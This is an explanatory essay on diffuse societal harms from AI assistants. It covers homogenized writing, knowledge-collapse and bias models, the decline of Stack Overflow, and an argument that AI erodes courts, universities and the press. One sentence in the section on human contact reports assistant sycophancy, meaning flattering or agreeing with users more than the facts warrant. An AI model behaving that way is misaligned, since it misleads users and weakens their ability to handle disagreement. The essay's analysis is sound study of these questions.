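# Diffuse societal harms from AI assistants and whether users or markets can correct them

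## What diffuse harm from AI assistants means

AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are general-purpose chatbots and writing aids built on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it. Diffuse harm is damage spread so widely that no single person's share is large enough to prompt a complaint. An assistant can cause it even when it works well for everyone who uses it. Much of the worry about assistants is instead about harm to individual users, who may get bad medical advice or give away a secret.

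Suppose a woman learns that the council plans to close her local library. She has never written to a politician, so she asks an AI assistant for help. It drafts a polite, orderly letter to her member of parliament, with one paragraph on children's reading and another on elderly residents. The letter is what she wanted, and she sends it. Millions of other people get similar help from the same model with their own libraries, bus routes and planning disputes, and many of their letters share a structure, a tone and some of the arguments.

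People already send many letters like hers. About half the emails to one British MP's office now involve some form of AI, according to a Guardian report relayed by EconoTimes in *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies’ Workload* (2026). The figure covers only one office, but the change behind it is general. Davey (2026) points out in *The Slop Gap* that writing to an MP used to take time, effort and some knowledge of how government works, and now takes much less of each.

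The library letter can illustrate three diffuse harms. One is homogenization, a fall in the variety of opinions, ideas or styles across a population. The public good at risk is a shared stock of differing views that anyone can draw on when the usual answer turns out to be wrong. A close real parallel to the letter comes from the petition site Change.org, which added an AI writing tool in 2023. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used the launch as a natural experiment and found that access to the tool changed the petitions' wording a great deal and made them more alike, but didn't make them more successful. The benefit to writers was therefore probably that petitions became easier to write.

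Deliberation means people giving, hearing and weighing one another's reasons before a collective decision. The public good here is a debate from which everyone can learn. Deliberation weakens if the MP cannot tell whether the paragraph on children's reading reflects the writer's own thinking or the model's tendencies, and it weakens further if the writer never considered the point. Institutional trust is the public's willingness to rely on bodies such as courts, universities and news organizations. The public good it sustains is a set of institutions whose statements people can accept without checking everything themselves. An MP's office may lose some of that trust if it falls behind with its post or answers one machine-written letter with another.

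The library letter proves none of this. It even contains a diffuse benefit, since someone who had never written to a politician has now done so. What it does show is where to look: at the sum of many acts, each of them lawful and useful to the person who performs it. Sweden's National Board of Trade makes the same point about regulation. Kommerskollegium's *Collective Societal Risks* (2026) describes risks that build up when millions of people repeatedly use lawful products, and separates language models from the ranking systems of social media. Ranking systems can split an audience into groups that see different things. A language model gives broadly similar answers to everybody, so the danger lies in presenting disputed knowledge as settled, at scale. (Assistants that remember past conversations do adapt to their users, so the sameness is a matter of degree.)

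### Public goods, free riding, exit and voice

An externality is a cost or benefit of a transaction that falls on people who are not party to it. The woman and the AI company have a deal that suits them both, but the MP's assistant, who must read and answer the letter, had no say in it, and neither did the constituents whose letters are further down the pile.

When AI assistants damage a public good, the harm falls on nearly everyone. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) defines a public good as one that nobody can feasibly withhold from the rest of a group if any member consumes it. The same good can be public for one group and private for another, as a street parade is public for people whose windows overlook the route but private for people who can see it only from paid seats.

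Olson, an economist, argued against the common assumption in the social sciences that people who share an interest will act together to further it. He began with firms in a competitive market, which would all gain from a higher price and could get it by producing less. But a firm that cuts its output alone sells less at the same price. Likewise, a firm that contributes to a lobby that might win the industry a tariff loses the money without making a noticeable difference, and if the others pay, it would benefit from the tariff anyway. Free riding means sharing the benefits of a public good while leaving others to provide it. Olson concluded that members of a large group will not act for their common interest unless someone compels them or offers each of them a separate reward for taking part. His best evidence was that, despite the force of patriotism, no major modern state has managed to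 support itself through voluntary contributions instead of taxes.

Small groups can cooperate more easily than large ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes David Hume's example of two neighbours who can easily agree to drain a meadow they own together, though a thousand people could not. Each neighbour knows that the whole project will stop if he fails to do his part.

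Customers can discipline a firm by leaving or by complaining, which the economist Albert Hirschman called "exit" and "voice" in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Both work most readily when the product is bad for the customer, as when bread is stale or a train is late. With diffuse harm, the product has served the customer well, and anyone who leaves or complains bears the whole burden of doing so while everyone shares the benefit. Hirschman also observed that nobody can fully exit a public good. Parents who move a child to a private school still live among people taught in public schools. Likewise, someone who gives up an AI assistant still lives with any effect it has had on public debate.

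### Individual, collective and societal harm

Legal scholars have met the same difficulty, because courts usually expect a victim. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, separates three kinds of harm, using the example of a facial recognition system that is biased against people of colour. Individual harm is the system's unfair treatment of an identifiable person. Collective harm is the sum of such harms across the people affected. Societal harm is damage to the interest that everyone, including people the system never scans, has in living in a society that treats its members equally. The integrity of the courts similarly matters even to people who never go to court.

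The line between collective and societal harm is less firm than it looks. Honest courts benefit even people who never enter one, because they make other people's promises more reliable, and an economist would include that gain in the sum of individual benefits. Smuha's distinction still matters in practice because European law relies heavily on individuals to challenge harmful practices, and generally requires them to show a breach of their own rights or a loss of their own. When a decline in public debate is spread across a hundred million people, each person's share is too small to support a claim.

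Smuha defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest. Diffuse harm, as the term is used here, need not involve any wrong, since neither the woman nor the assistant has done anything improper. But it shares several features with the societal harm Smuha describes, which tends to appear late and comes from the accumulation of acts that may each be fairly benign. Smuha compares societal harm to pollution, where someone in one city may be indifferent to a practice that eventually hurts people in another country.

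### A worked example

A hypothetical example illustrates the incentive. An assistant has 100 million users, and each gains $10 a month in saved time and better letters. Each person's use also costs society $15 a month through its small effect on variety, debate and trust, and all 100 million users share that cost equally.

| Situation | Gain from own use | Share of the cost | Result for one person |
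|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the assistant | $10 | $15 | −$5 |
| One person quits, the rest stay | $0 | $14.99999985 | −$14.99999985 |
| Everyone quits | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| One person stays, the rest quit | $10 | $0.00000015 | +$9.99999985 |

Everyone ends up $5 a month worse off than if the assistant did not exist, a total loss of $500 million a month. Yet a person who quits alone gives up $10 in benefit and avoids only fifteen millionths of a cent in harm. Each person is better off staying, whatever the others do. This makes it a prisoner's dilemma, where each party's best choice leads to a worse result for all. Decades before Olson, Vilfredo Pareto described the same structure in general terms, saying that when everyone else refrains from a harmful act, the one who commits it gains far more than he loses as a member of the community.

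Suppose an assistant is worth *b* to each user, and each person's use does harm *c*, spread evenly over *n* people. If *b* is less than *c* but more than *c*/*n*, it is in each user's interest to keep using the assistant, even though its use does more harm than good in total. With 100 million people, *c*/*n* is almost nothing, so nearly any product that is harmful overall will still be worth keeping for each user. Formal models of shared loss allow the harm to be spread unevenly and the benefit to vary. In a recent example, *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models how people's sensible decisions to hand work to AI can together weaken shared standards of knowledge.

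### What the example does not prove

Users have "no reason to punish the company" only in the sense that they have no self-interested reason. One departure saves the leaver next to nothing, but it saves everyone else $15 in total. A user who counted other people's losses as fully as their own would leave, because $15 is more than the $10 they would give up. Anyone who weighs a stranger's dollar at more than about two-thirds of their own should leave too. That fraction is *b* divided by *c*, and it stays practically the same whether the assistant has a thousand users or a billion. Most people give strangers much less weight than that in an ordinary purchase.

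In the example, each of 100 million people loses an imperceptible amount, yet the losses still total $15. This counts against Olson's claim that even a wholly unselfish member of a large group would not contribute, because the effect would be imperceptible. He compared someone who contributed anyway to a man trying to hold back a flood with a pail. His claim can be defended only if a loss that nobody perceives is no loss at all.

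Philosophers disagree about whether a single act matters when only many such acts together make a noticeable difference. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, discusses a case from Derek Parfit in which ten thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men. One pint gives each man an extra drop, too little for him to feel, though all the pints together would relieve his thirst. The usual reply is that a single act still makes an expected difference, because it has a small chance of triggering a large effect. Suppose an assistant damages public debate only each time another million people take it up, and society then loses $15 million a month. Each user has about a one-in-a-million chance of triggering that loss, so the expected loss per user is about $15 a month. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption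 and Structural Injustice*, sets out objections to this reply. People are often fairly sure that they are nowhere near a threshold, and some thresholds may be so vague that no single act could cross one.

The example avoids this dispute by assuming that costs add up dollar by dollar. That seems roughly right for an overworked MP's office, since each extra letter takes some time to read, but it is much less clear for trust in the courts.

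It also assumes that nobody replaces the user who leaves. Venkatesh calls the opposite case pre-emption, and illustrates it with a chemist who is offered a job in weapons research and knows that another scientist will do the same work if he declines. His refusal changes nothing, although the work matters a great deal. Users of assistants could be replaced in a similar way if the company cuts its price to win back customers or gives the freed computing capacity to someone else. A departure spares others $15 if nobody replaces the user, $10 on average if one newcomer arrives for every three users who leave, and nothing if one arrives for every departure.

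The example also doesn't show that people will stay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a lot of collective action happens even among large numbers of strangers, perhaps because people have motives other than self-interest. Hila summarizes the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's criticism of Olson. Ostrom found that real groups often cooperate when their members deal with one another repeatedly and can talk. Users of an assistant are badly placed to do that because they seldom know who else uses it, or for what.

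### Four conditions for punishment by users

Users can punish a company for a diffuse harm, by leaving or complaining, only if they notice the harm. The woman with the library letter sees her own letter but not the others in the MP's inbox. Users must also trace the harm to a product. If ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all produce similar letters, and public debate was already poor, it is hard to know which company to blame, or whether to blame any. Smuha treats both obstacles as a single "knowledge gap" and adds that the delay between use and damage widens it.

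Users must then care enough about other people to give something up. Smuha's "threshold problem" is that a person's own loss looks too small to justify a challenge, and the "egocentrism problem" is that people accept a harmful practice in return for a personal gain. Experiments can test how much users will give up once they know about a shared harm.

Finally, they must expect their leaving to matter. Nefsky argues that conscience alone is not enough reason to refuse to take part in something harmful if the refusal won't help. If the aim is only to express concern for the thirsty men, holding up a banner does as well as giving water. Similarly, a user who only wants to express disapproval of an AI company can post an angry message and keep the subscription.

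Users who care about harm to others may still keep using an AI assistant if they doubt that it causes the harm. For example, a user might weigh strangers' losses as heavily as their own but see at most an even chance that the assistant is damaging public debate. If they estimate that quitting would spare other people an expected $7.50 a month, and the assistant is worth $10 a month to them, they will keep it.

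## The argument that markets cannot price the damage

Prices might discourage people from causing a diffuse harm where conscience does not, but only if they have to pay for that harm. Subscribers to ChatGPT or Claude pay for the assistant's services but not for any harm their use does to public knowledge or debate.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) give the fullest economic account of where this leads in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. They argue that AI advice can benefit each person who takes it and still, over time, deplete the knowledge everyone relies on.

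### Learning as a by-product

Good decisions require two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is the same for everyone, such as how bonds behave or how a disease progresses. Context-specific knowledge concerns one case, such as when a particular investor will need the money or what else is wrong with a particular patient. Each kind makes the other more useful. For example, a doctor who has noted every symptom still can't treat a disease that nobody understands.

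People often acquire both kinds of knowledge at once. A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug does it to fix their own system, but also learns something other engineers could use. Writing it up on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, mostly helps strangers. Shared knowledge therefore grows largely as a by-product of people solving their own problems, which leaves it open to free riding.

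Acemoglu and colleagues put this into equations. In simplified notation, a person's knowledge of their own situation is

*Y* = *p* + *ue* + *A*

*Y* is the precision of that knowledge, meaning one divided by the variance of the person's error, so a higher number means greater accuracy. *p* is the precision they start with, *e* is the effort they put into learning, *u* is how much a unit of effort teaches them about their own case, and *A* is the precision of the AI's advice. Their payoff is

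payoff = *m*G(*X*) + (1 − *m*)G(*X*)G(*Y*) − *e*ᵏ/*k*

*X* is the precision of the general knowledge that everyone shares. G converts a precision into the chance that a guess is close enough to the truth to be useful, which is about 68% at a precision of 1 and 95% at a precision of 4. A share *m* of the payoff requires only general knowledge, and the remaining 1 − *m* requires both kinds of knowledge. The last term is the cost of effort, and *k*, which is greater than 1, sets how steeply that cost rises.

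People add effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in:

(1 − *m*)G(*X*)*u*g(*Y*) = *e*ᵏ⁻¹

Here g(*Y*) is how much one more unit of precision improves a person's chance of being right. It falls from 0.24 at a precision of 1 to 0.027 at a precision of 4. Accurate AI advice raises *Y*, which lowers g(*Y*), so people learn less. A larger stock of general knowledge leads people to learn more, because it makes knowing one's own case more valuable.

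The stock itself changes from one period to the next:

next period's *X* = 1 ÷ [*d* + 1 ÷ (*X* + *vNe*)]

*N* is the number of people who pool what they learn, *v* is how much public knowledge each unit of effort produces, and *d* is how fast knowledge goes out of date as markets, diseases and software change. The condition for effort does not include *v* because each person's addition to the stock of public knowledge is too small to affect their own payoff, so nobody takes it into account.

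### The two steady states

Over many periods, the stock of general knowledge settles at a steady level, which can be zero. With no general knowledge, G(*X*) is zero, so knowing one's own case brings no reward and nobody makes an effort to learn. Acemoglu and colleagues call this knowledge collapse. The AI's advice can be as accurate as before, but people can no longer do anything useful with it. In the other steady state, general knowledge is high, and new learning replaces it as fast as it goes out of date.

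Which of these a society reaches depends on how sharply people cut their effort when learning pays less. This sensitivity is 1 ÷ (*k* − 1), the percentage fall in effort for each 1% fall in its reward. If it is below 4, any society that starts with some general knowledge ends up in the high state. Better AI lowers the high state but doesn't set off a self-reinforcing collapse.

If the number is above 4, there is a tipping point. Below it, a smaller stock makes learning less worthwhile, which shrinks the stock further. More accurate AI raises the tipping point and lowers the high state until, at a certain accuracy, the two meet and disappear. Above that accuracy, the stock falls to zero regardless of where it started.

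The figure of 4 comes from the model's mathematics and is not based on data. The condition is demanding because a 10% fall in the reward for learning would have to cut effort by about a third. Acemoglu and colleagues think medicine is safer than most fields because doctors must complete years of training whatever the reward. The case for collapse is therefore much weaker than the case for gradual erosion.

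### Why better advice can leave everyone worse off

Erosion is enough to make the economists' case against relying on markets. The table applies the equations to invented values (*m* = 0, *k* = 2, *u* = 1, *p* = 1, *vN* = 10 and *d* = 0.25), with which collapse cannot reinforce itself.

| Precision of AI advice | Effort | Right about own case | Right about general facts | Long-run payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
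| 0 (no AI) | 0.171 | 72% | 83% | 0.585 |
| 1 | 0.075 | 85% | 76% | 0.646 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 95% | 61% | 0.579 |
| 8 | 0.0004 | 99.7% | 28% | 0.277 |

Moderately accurate AI helps people because it improves their knowledge of their own cases and reduces general knowledge only slightly. At a precision of 3, people are slightly worse off than they would be without AI, and at 8 they are much worse off, even though the advice is almost perfect.

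As accuracy rises, the direct gain from further improvement shrinks, because someone who is right 95% of the time has little left to gain. Each further loss of general knowledge also does more harm, because less of it is left. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the long-run payoff rises to a single peak and then declines, unless people start out knowing very little about their own situations.

No one has a reason to stop at the level of AI precision where payoffs peak. Suppose AI advice has a precision of 1 and a rival company offers 3. A user who switches gets a payoff of about 0.73 at first, up from 0.646, because the stock of general knowledge has not yet shrunk. After it shrinks, everyone gets 0.579, but a user who gives up AI while others keep using it gets only 0.42. The model contains no companies or prices and takes the accuracy of AI as given. Applying it to markets requires the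 added assumption that companies compete to give better advice, which they plainly do.

### Less accurate advice and better pooling

Acemoglu and colleagues propose that a regulator could add random error to AI advice. They derive a two-phase policy for the case in which collapse can feed on itself. The regulator first suppresses the advice entirely, so that people go back to learning for themselves and the shared stock of knowledge recovers. It then allows advice up to the accuracy that maximizes the long-run payoff. If the stock is already large enough, the first phase is unnecessary. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for policymakers, describes the two phases as a temporary moratorium followed by a permanent cap.

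The proposal is hard to accept as it stands. The proof uses a policy's average payoff over an unlimited future, so a moratorium of any finite length counts for nothing. People who would get worse medical advice during those years might weigh it differently. The regulator would also need to know which level of accuracy is best. When a very large number of people pool their knowledge, that level is 1/*k* of the accuracy that causes collapse. In the collapse-prone case *k* is less than 1.25, so the best accuracy is less than 20% below the level that causes collapse, and nobody has measured either one.

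Better pooling of knowledge is the more attractive remedy because it has no such drawback. Raising *N* through public forums, open repositories and professional networks always increases the long-run payoff. It also raises the accuracy at which collapse occurs, but only with the logarithm of *N*, so to withstand twice the accuracy, a society must roughly square the number of people who pool what they learn.

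### Experts, synthetic data and AI that helps people learn

In the model, people are all alike, each generation lives for one period, and nobody's main work is to maintain shared knowledge. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real societies have people who do this work. Anthropologists have argued that grandmothers past childbearing age helped shape human evolution by using decades of experience to help younger relatives survive. Senior doctors, engineers and teachers may play a similar role. They are rewarded through their apprentices and reputations, so they still have a reason to work when an assistant answers a beginner's question.

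This is a good objection to collapse, because a steady supply of knowledge from experts would keep the stock above zero even if beginners stopped learning. It is less effective against erosion. Acemoglu and colleagues had already considered another steady supply, synthetic data, which AI systems generate without human effort. With a constant amount of it, the stock never reaches zero, but more accurate advice still lowers the stock by discouraging everyone else from learning. The same mathematics would apply to a fixed group of experts. To remove the problem, the supply from experts or machines would have to grow as other people's learning declined.

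AI systems could perhaps provide that growth in some fields. They can create new knowledge where a computer can check the result, as in games, the search for faster algorithms and formal proofs. Much programming also fits, since a program either runs or fails. It is harder to see how an AI system could check its own claims about local politics or a patient's pain unless a person finds out the facts.

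AI can also make human learning more productive. The main disagreement is over whether it mostly complements or replaces learning, and Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge evidence on both sides. AI has helped scientists design new proteins and has helped customer service agents by giving them background information about the problem they are handling. Studies of students and writers more often find that AI reduces effort or recall.

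In one version of the model, better AI can improve the pooling of knowledge as well as personal advice. The stock of knowledge still shrinks towards zero when the AI is very accurate, unless pooling improves fast enough. With *k* = 2, pooling would have to grow by about 65% or more for each unit of precision the AI gains. Nobody has measured that rate, and an assistant that explains every subject well to anyone who asks might conceivably reach it.

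### A bias too small to correct

The lack of incentive also applies to the slant of what people write. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, imagine a journalist who uses an AI assistant to save time. She can accept its first draft, spend effort on steering it towards her own view, or write the article herself. The result of steering is a compromise:

article = *w* × (the view she conveys) + (1 − *w*) × (the AI's default)

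The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1, and rises as she steers the assistant by describing her view more precisely through longer prompts, further conversation or editing. Her total loss is the square of the gap between the article and the one she would have written, plus the effort of steering. People with common views accept the default, people with less common views steer, and those with the most unusual views write the article themselves.

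Suppose the AI's default leans slightly to one side of the average user. Because the loss is the square of the gap between an article and the user's views, a small lean adds little to the average loss. If users' views have a variance of 1 and everyone accepts the default, a lean of 0.1 raises the average loss from 1 to 1.01, but it moves the average article by the full 0.1. That shift is ten times as large as the increase in average loss, and the ratio grows as the lean gets smaller. Nearly half the users are better off, because the default has moved towards them. A company watching its ratings and complaints would have little reason to suspect a problem.

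Kellogg Insight's *The Big Trade-off at the Heart of Generative AI* (2023) gives the example of choosing whether to call an event a "protest" or a "riot". Few writers in a hurry would spend long on one word, but thousands of such choices can affect how readers see the event. Martin told the magazine that "any AI bias can actually turn into a societal bias".

Castro and colleagues prove that users in their model always correct part of the bias. It passes to society in full only in the limiting case where steering the AI and working without it both take prohibitive effort. If either takes no effort, the bias disappears from the average output. The proof assumes, however, that users know both their own views and the AI's default, and users who don't notice a slant can't correct it.

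Market incentives help here, since people like assistants that are easy to steer and companies gain by providing them. Custom instructions and memory of past conversations both make it easier to get a draft that sounds like its author. But in the knowledge-collapse model, an assistant that knows its user well also discourages learning, so the same improvement could reduce one diffuse harm and increase another.

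### When users would be better off without AI

Braess's paradox is that adding a road to a network can make everyone's journey longer, even though each driver takes the fastest route. Taitler and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI*, found a counterpart in the competition between an AI service and a public forum such as Stack Overflow. In their model, the AI is most useful just after training and becomes less useful as its information ages. The forum becomes more useful as more people take part. In each round, users choose between the two, and the AI company decides whether to pay for retraining.

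In the paper's main example, a freshly trained AI gives each user a benefit of 3, which halves every round until the company retrains it. The forum gives each user 1 if everybody uses it and nothing if nobody does. Suppose everyone starts with the AI and then always chooses whichever service was better in the previous round. They stay with the AI even when it is badly outdated, because the empty forum gives them nothing, so the company has no reason to pay for retraining. Over 20 rounds each user receives a total benefit of about 6, compared with 20 from the forum if there were no AI and 60 from an AI retrained every round.

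A user who returns to the forum alone finds nobody there. This is close to a product market trap, in which people keep using a product they would prefer did not exist. Taitler and Ben-Porat show that a regulator could prevent the loss by limiting the time between training rounds, even without knowing the company's plans or its share of users.

Their theorem shows only that such a loss is possible, not that it is usual. In their own version of the example, where users choose with some randomness, the company makes the most money by retraining seven times in 20 rounds, and users end up better off than with the forum alone. The model also has only one AI company. With several, a company that let its assistant become outdated would lose customers to one that didn't. But the model is too optimistic in assuming that retraining fully restores the AI's quality even if nobody has written anything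 on the forum for years.

Companies that retrain models on the public web will take in more and more AI-written text. Model collapse is the loss of accuracy and variety in models that learn from the output of earlier ones. Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, study pairs of people who produce something together, each of whom can work by hand, use AI or do nothing. They assume that AI's work gets worse as more people use it. AI still raises welfare in tasks that people would otherwise leave undone, such as transcribing recordings. In tasks that people would do anyway, such as journalism, it always lowers welfare if the collapse is strong enough that some people keep working by hand. Those people put in the same effort and produce the same work as before, but they are worse off because their partners now contribute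 worse work. AI users must be equally badly off, because otherwise the people working by hand would switch. In the paper's illustrative example, half the population turns to AI and the average payoff falls from 2.5 to 2.25. The argument is weakest in its assumption that AI gets worse with use. Assistants have improved greatly since 2022 while their use has grown rapidly, so better training has so far outweighed any collapse.

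### The decline of Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

Stack Overflow is the closest thing to a test of these models. Programmers posted 969 new questions there in September 2026, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026). The monthly count peaked at about 207,000 in March 2014 and was 109,000 in November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives yearly totals, and Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports how many developers in its annual survey used AI tools.

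| Year | New questions | Surveyed developers using AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 (peak year) | 2,184,000 | not asked |
| 2022 | 1,336,000 | not asked |
| 2023 | 789,000 | 44% |
| 2024 | 399,000 | 62% |
| 2025 | 109,000 | 79% |
| January–July 2026 | 12,000 | – |

The decline began before ChatGPT appeared. Monthly questions had already nearly halved, and many programmers blame moderators who closed questions quickly and were rude to beginners. But that drop took more than eight years, and questions then fell by a further 99% in less than four. Moderation was an old complaint, so it can't easily explain why the decline suddenly sped up. AI assistants are probably responsible for most of the later fall.

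The drop in questions fits the prediction that people will add less to the public stock of knowledge, but it doesn't show that the stock has shrunk. PPC Land points out that the count leaves out reading, answers and edits, and that the site still holds about 24 million questions and 36 million answers. Many of the missing questions may also have been repeats. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a study by Neha Sharma and Simin Li of 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023. After ChatGPT's launch, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, while questions that combined topics in a new way rose by 3.9%. If people had taken only their routine questions to AI, the forum would have lost little of value.

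That finding is now out of date. Sharma and Li's figures imply tens of thousands of novel questions a month in 2023, but by September 2026 the site was receiving fewer than 1,000 questions a month in total. Stack Overflow's management is more hopeful. The company says, in a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), that 64% of surveyed developers visit less often for simple questions, but that developers also report asking more advanced ones and using the site to check AI-generated answers. The share of advanced questions may well have risen, but their number has almost certainly fallen because the site now receives so few questions.

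Experts have been leaving too, which matters for Robbins's objection because they might have kept up the supply of shared knowledge while beginners turned to AI. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). Some of them may now be teaching colleagues or writing documentation instead, which his count would not include.

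Much of the knowledge that programmers once posted may still exist in private. KIberblick notes that a solution found with an AI agent stays in one person's chat history, where the next person with the same problem can't find it. An AI company that trains on its users' conversations could pool far more of these solutions than any forum. Outsiders could then use the knowledge only through that company's product, and could not inspect or correct it as they can a public answer.

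No one has shown the later step in the argument either, in which programmers start to make worse decisions because the shared stock has run down. The first sign would probably be poor AI advice about new programming tools that few people have discussed in public. It is an open question, as KIberblick says, whether models can learn those tools from documentation and code alone.

Markets do price some public knowledge. Reddit earned $36 million in one quarter from licensing its data, PPC Land reports. Stack Overflow also sells access to its archive, although the open licences on its content weaken its bargaining position. These payments give the platforms a reason to keep their communities active. They give an engineer much less reason to write up a bug, because the money goes to the platform and the engineer is still unpaid.

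Wikipedia seems to have held up much better than Stack Overflow. PPC Land reports that Wikipedia's human traffic fell by 8% over a year, while automated programs that collect its text raised total visits. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research which found that people read and write fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects that ChatGPT handles well. The difference between the two sites may be partly because a Stack Overflow question is usually a by-product of someone's own problem, whereas volunteers write Wikipedia articles to share knowledge. That explanation would support both the knowledge-collapse model and Robbins's objection to it. The comparison is rough, though, because it sets a fall in readers against a fall in questions. The number of active Wikipedia editors would be a better test.

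## The argument that assistants weaken courts, universities and the press

In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, moderately accurate AI advice makes people better off, but advice that is too accurate does harm. Hartzog and Silbey (2025), two law professors at Boston University, see no safe level of AI for courts, universities or newspapers. Their paper, *How AI Destroys Institutions*, argues that AI systems weaken civic institutions even when the systems work as intended, and calls them "a death sentence for civic institutions".

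### Expertise, slow decisions and human contact

In this argument, an institution is the set of shared norms and values that governs a whole field, such as medicine or education. Medicine is an institution, while a hospital is an organization with staff, a budget and a building. Much of medicine consists of unwritten habits, such as when a junior doctor should defer to a senior one and when to speak up. An institution lasts only while people inside and outside it believe in its purpose and competence. Journalists maintain that belief in their field partly by checking facts and printing corrections.

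Institutions also have to adapt. The March of Dimes, an American charity founded to cure polio, turned to birth defects and premature birth after the polio vaccine succeeded. Hartzog and Silbey think such changes depend on people who know their field, have time to argue before they decide, and get on well enough to disagree. AI systems make it easy for people to hand over this work, a property that scholars of technology call an "affordance".

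Employees pass on expertise at work, for example when one takes over from another and adapts what she learned to new circumstances. Once AI looks good enough to do the work, financial pressure pushes the organization to use it, and employees stop passing on their expertise. Hartzog and Silbey think this harms the institution whether the AI is right or wrong. Someone must find and fix its mistakes, and when it is right, the staff lose their skill and standing, and newcomers never acquire either.

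Slow decisions are useful because each stage gives somebody a chance to object. Hartzog and Silbey imagine a taxpayer who learns that the tax authority's new AI system has found he owes $100,000. Officials can't explain how it reached the figure but assume that it doesn't make errors. Even if the figure is right, he has no reasons to accept or dispute, and no way to know whether the same rule applies to his neighbour. The judgement has moved from tax officials to software developers, whom he can't question. AI also removes people who might refuse to go along. When a Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American missile launch, the officer Stanislav Petrov disobeyed orders by not passing the alarm to his superiors. They argue that an AI system has nothing at stake and no impulse to defy anyone.

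Human contact matters because it teaches colleagues and neighbours to deal with disagreement. Assistants offer less practice at this, partly because of sycophancy, their tendency to agree with or flatter users more than the facts warrant. Hartzog and Silbey draw on the political scientist Robert Putnam, who argued that societies depend on "generalized reciprocity", the habit of doing favours in the confidence that someone else will eventually return them. People who turn to a machine for company or advice spend less time building that confidence.

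### How a satisfied reader can harm a newspaper

In the economists' account, a user's satisfaction doesn't reflect harm to others. Hartzog and Silbey's argument implies a worse problem, because the features users enjoy, such as speed, agreement and not having to deal with anyone else, are the ones that do the damage. Satisfaction and harm could therefore rise together, and making assistants more private or less biased would not help.

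This also makes the argument hard to test. If right and wrong answers both weaken an institution, no measure of an assistant's quality can count against the claim. A fair test would check whether organizations that have adopted AI lose skill and public trust faster than similar ones that haven't, but Hartzog and Silbey cite no such comparison.

Suppose a man has read his town's newspaper online every morning for years. He starts asking an assistant what the council did, and it gives him an accurate three-sentence summary of the paper's report. Satisfied, he stops visiting the site. The paper loses the advertising revenue from his visits and the chance to sell him a subscription. He no longer sees who wrote the report or whether the paper has since corrected it. In July 2026, Luis Jiménez of the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service broadcasters, complained that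 AI companies were making bylines and editorial principles "invisible to audiences", according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

If enough readers do the same, the paper lays off its council reporter, and the trainee at the next desk has nobody to learn from. Councillors no longer face questions they would rather avoid. The assistant still answers the man every morning, but it now relies on the council's press releases. Its answers are as fluent as before, so he can't see what is missing. The lack of scrutiny also affects his neighbours, including those who have never used an assistant.

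The story applies Hartzog and Silbey's reasoning, but they don't tell it themselves. Their pages on the press mainly cover "AI slop", cheaply produced machine-made content that competes with reporting for attention, and newsrooms that use AI to take shortcuts. But the story has the advantage that researchers can measure its early steps.

### What the argument rests on

The support for Hartzog and Silbey's main claims varies a great deal.

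| Claim | Support they give |
|---|---|
| People think less critically about work they do with AI | A survey in which office workers described their own effort |
| Poor AI output damages respect between colleagues | A survey of people who had received it: 54% thought the sender less creative, 42% less trustworthy |
| AI in class weakens ties with teachers | A survey in which half of students agreed |
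| Public bodies rely on AI that invents facts | News reports about the US drug regulator's assistant and an Alaskan school policy that cited non-existent studies |
| Hidden rules cost an institution its legitimacy | Legal and sociological theory |
| Institutions that adopt AI will decay | Inference from the other claims |

The surveys record what people felt or remembered, and none follows an institution over time. Colleagues probably also think less of someone who sends them poor work written without AI. The reports of invented studies are good evidence that officials sometimes trust AI too much, but they involve malfunctions, so they don't support the argument's distinctive claim that AI does harm when it works well.

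Several of the argument's most serious examples don't involve assistants. Hartzog and Silbey use "AI" to cover facial recognition, risk scores for defendants and automated decisions on benefits, as well as language models. Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, praises their paper but wishes they had put the word "Generative" in the title, since the critique concerns current approaches to AI. Narrowing the paper to generative AI would suit a discussion of ChatGPT or Claude, but the case about courts would lose much of its evidence, which comes from older scoring systems. Their leading example is the Department of Government Efficiency, which used AI on US federal data and replaced officials who might have resisted its decisions. Political leaders had chosen to cut the government, so the episode doesn't show what AI does to an institution whose leaders want to preserve it.

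They also argue that AI only draws on the past and rarely produces original ideas. That was a common view when they wrote, but it is hard to defend now that AI systems find new algorithms and proofs.

The fault may not lie in the design of AI systems. Hartzog and Silbey discuss a proposal by Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson under which public bodies would adopt AI only where a named person stays accountable and staff can check the system's work. They reply that people under pressure to save time or money would weaken such rules, so they prefer legal bans on some uses. The reply is plausible, but it blames incentives rather than design. An organization with better incentives might use the same system safely, although Hartzog and Silbey insist that even the best deployment does substantial harm.

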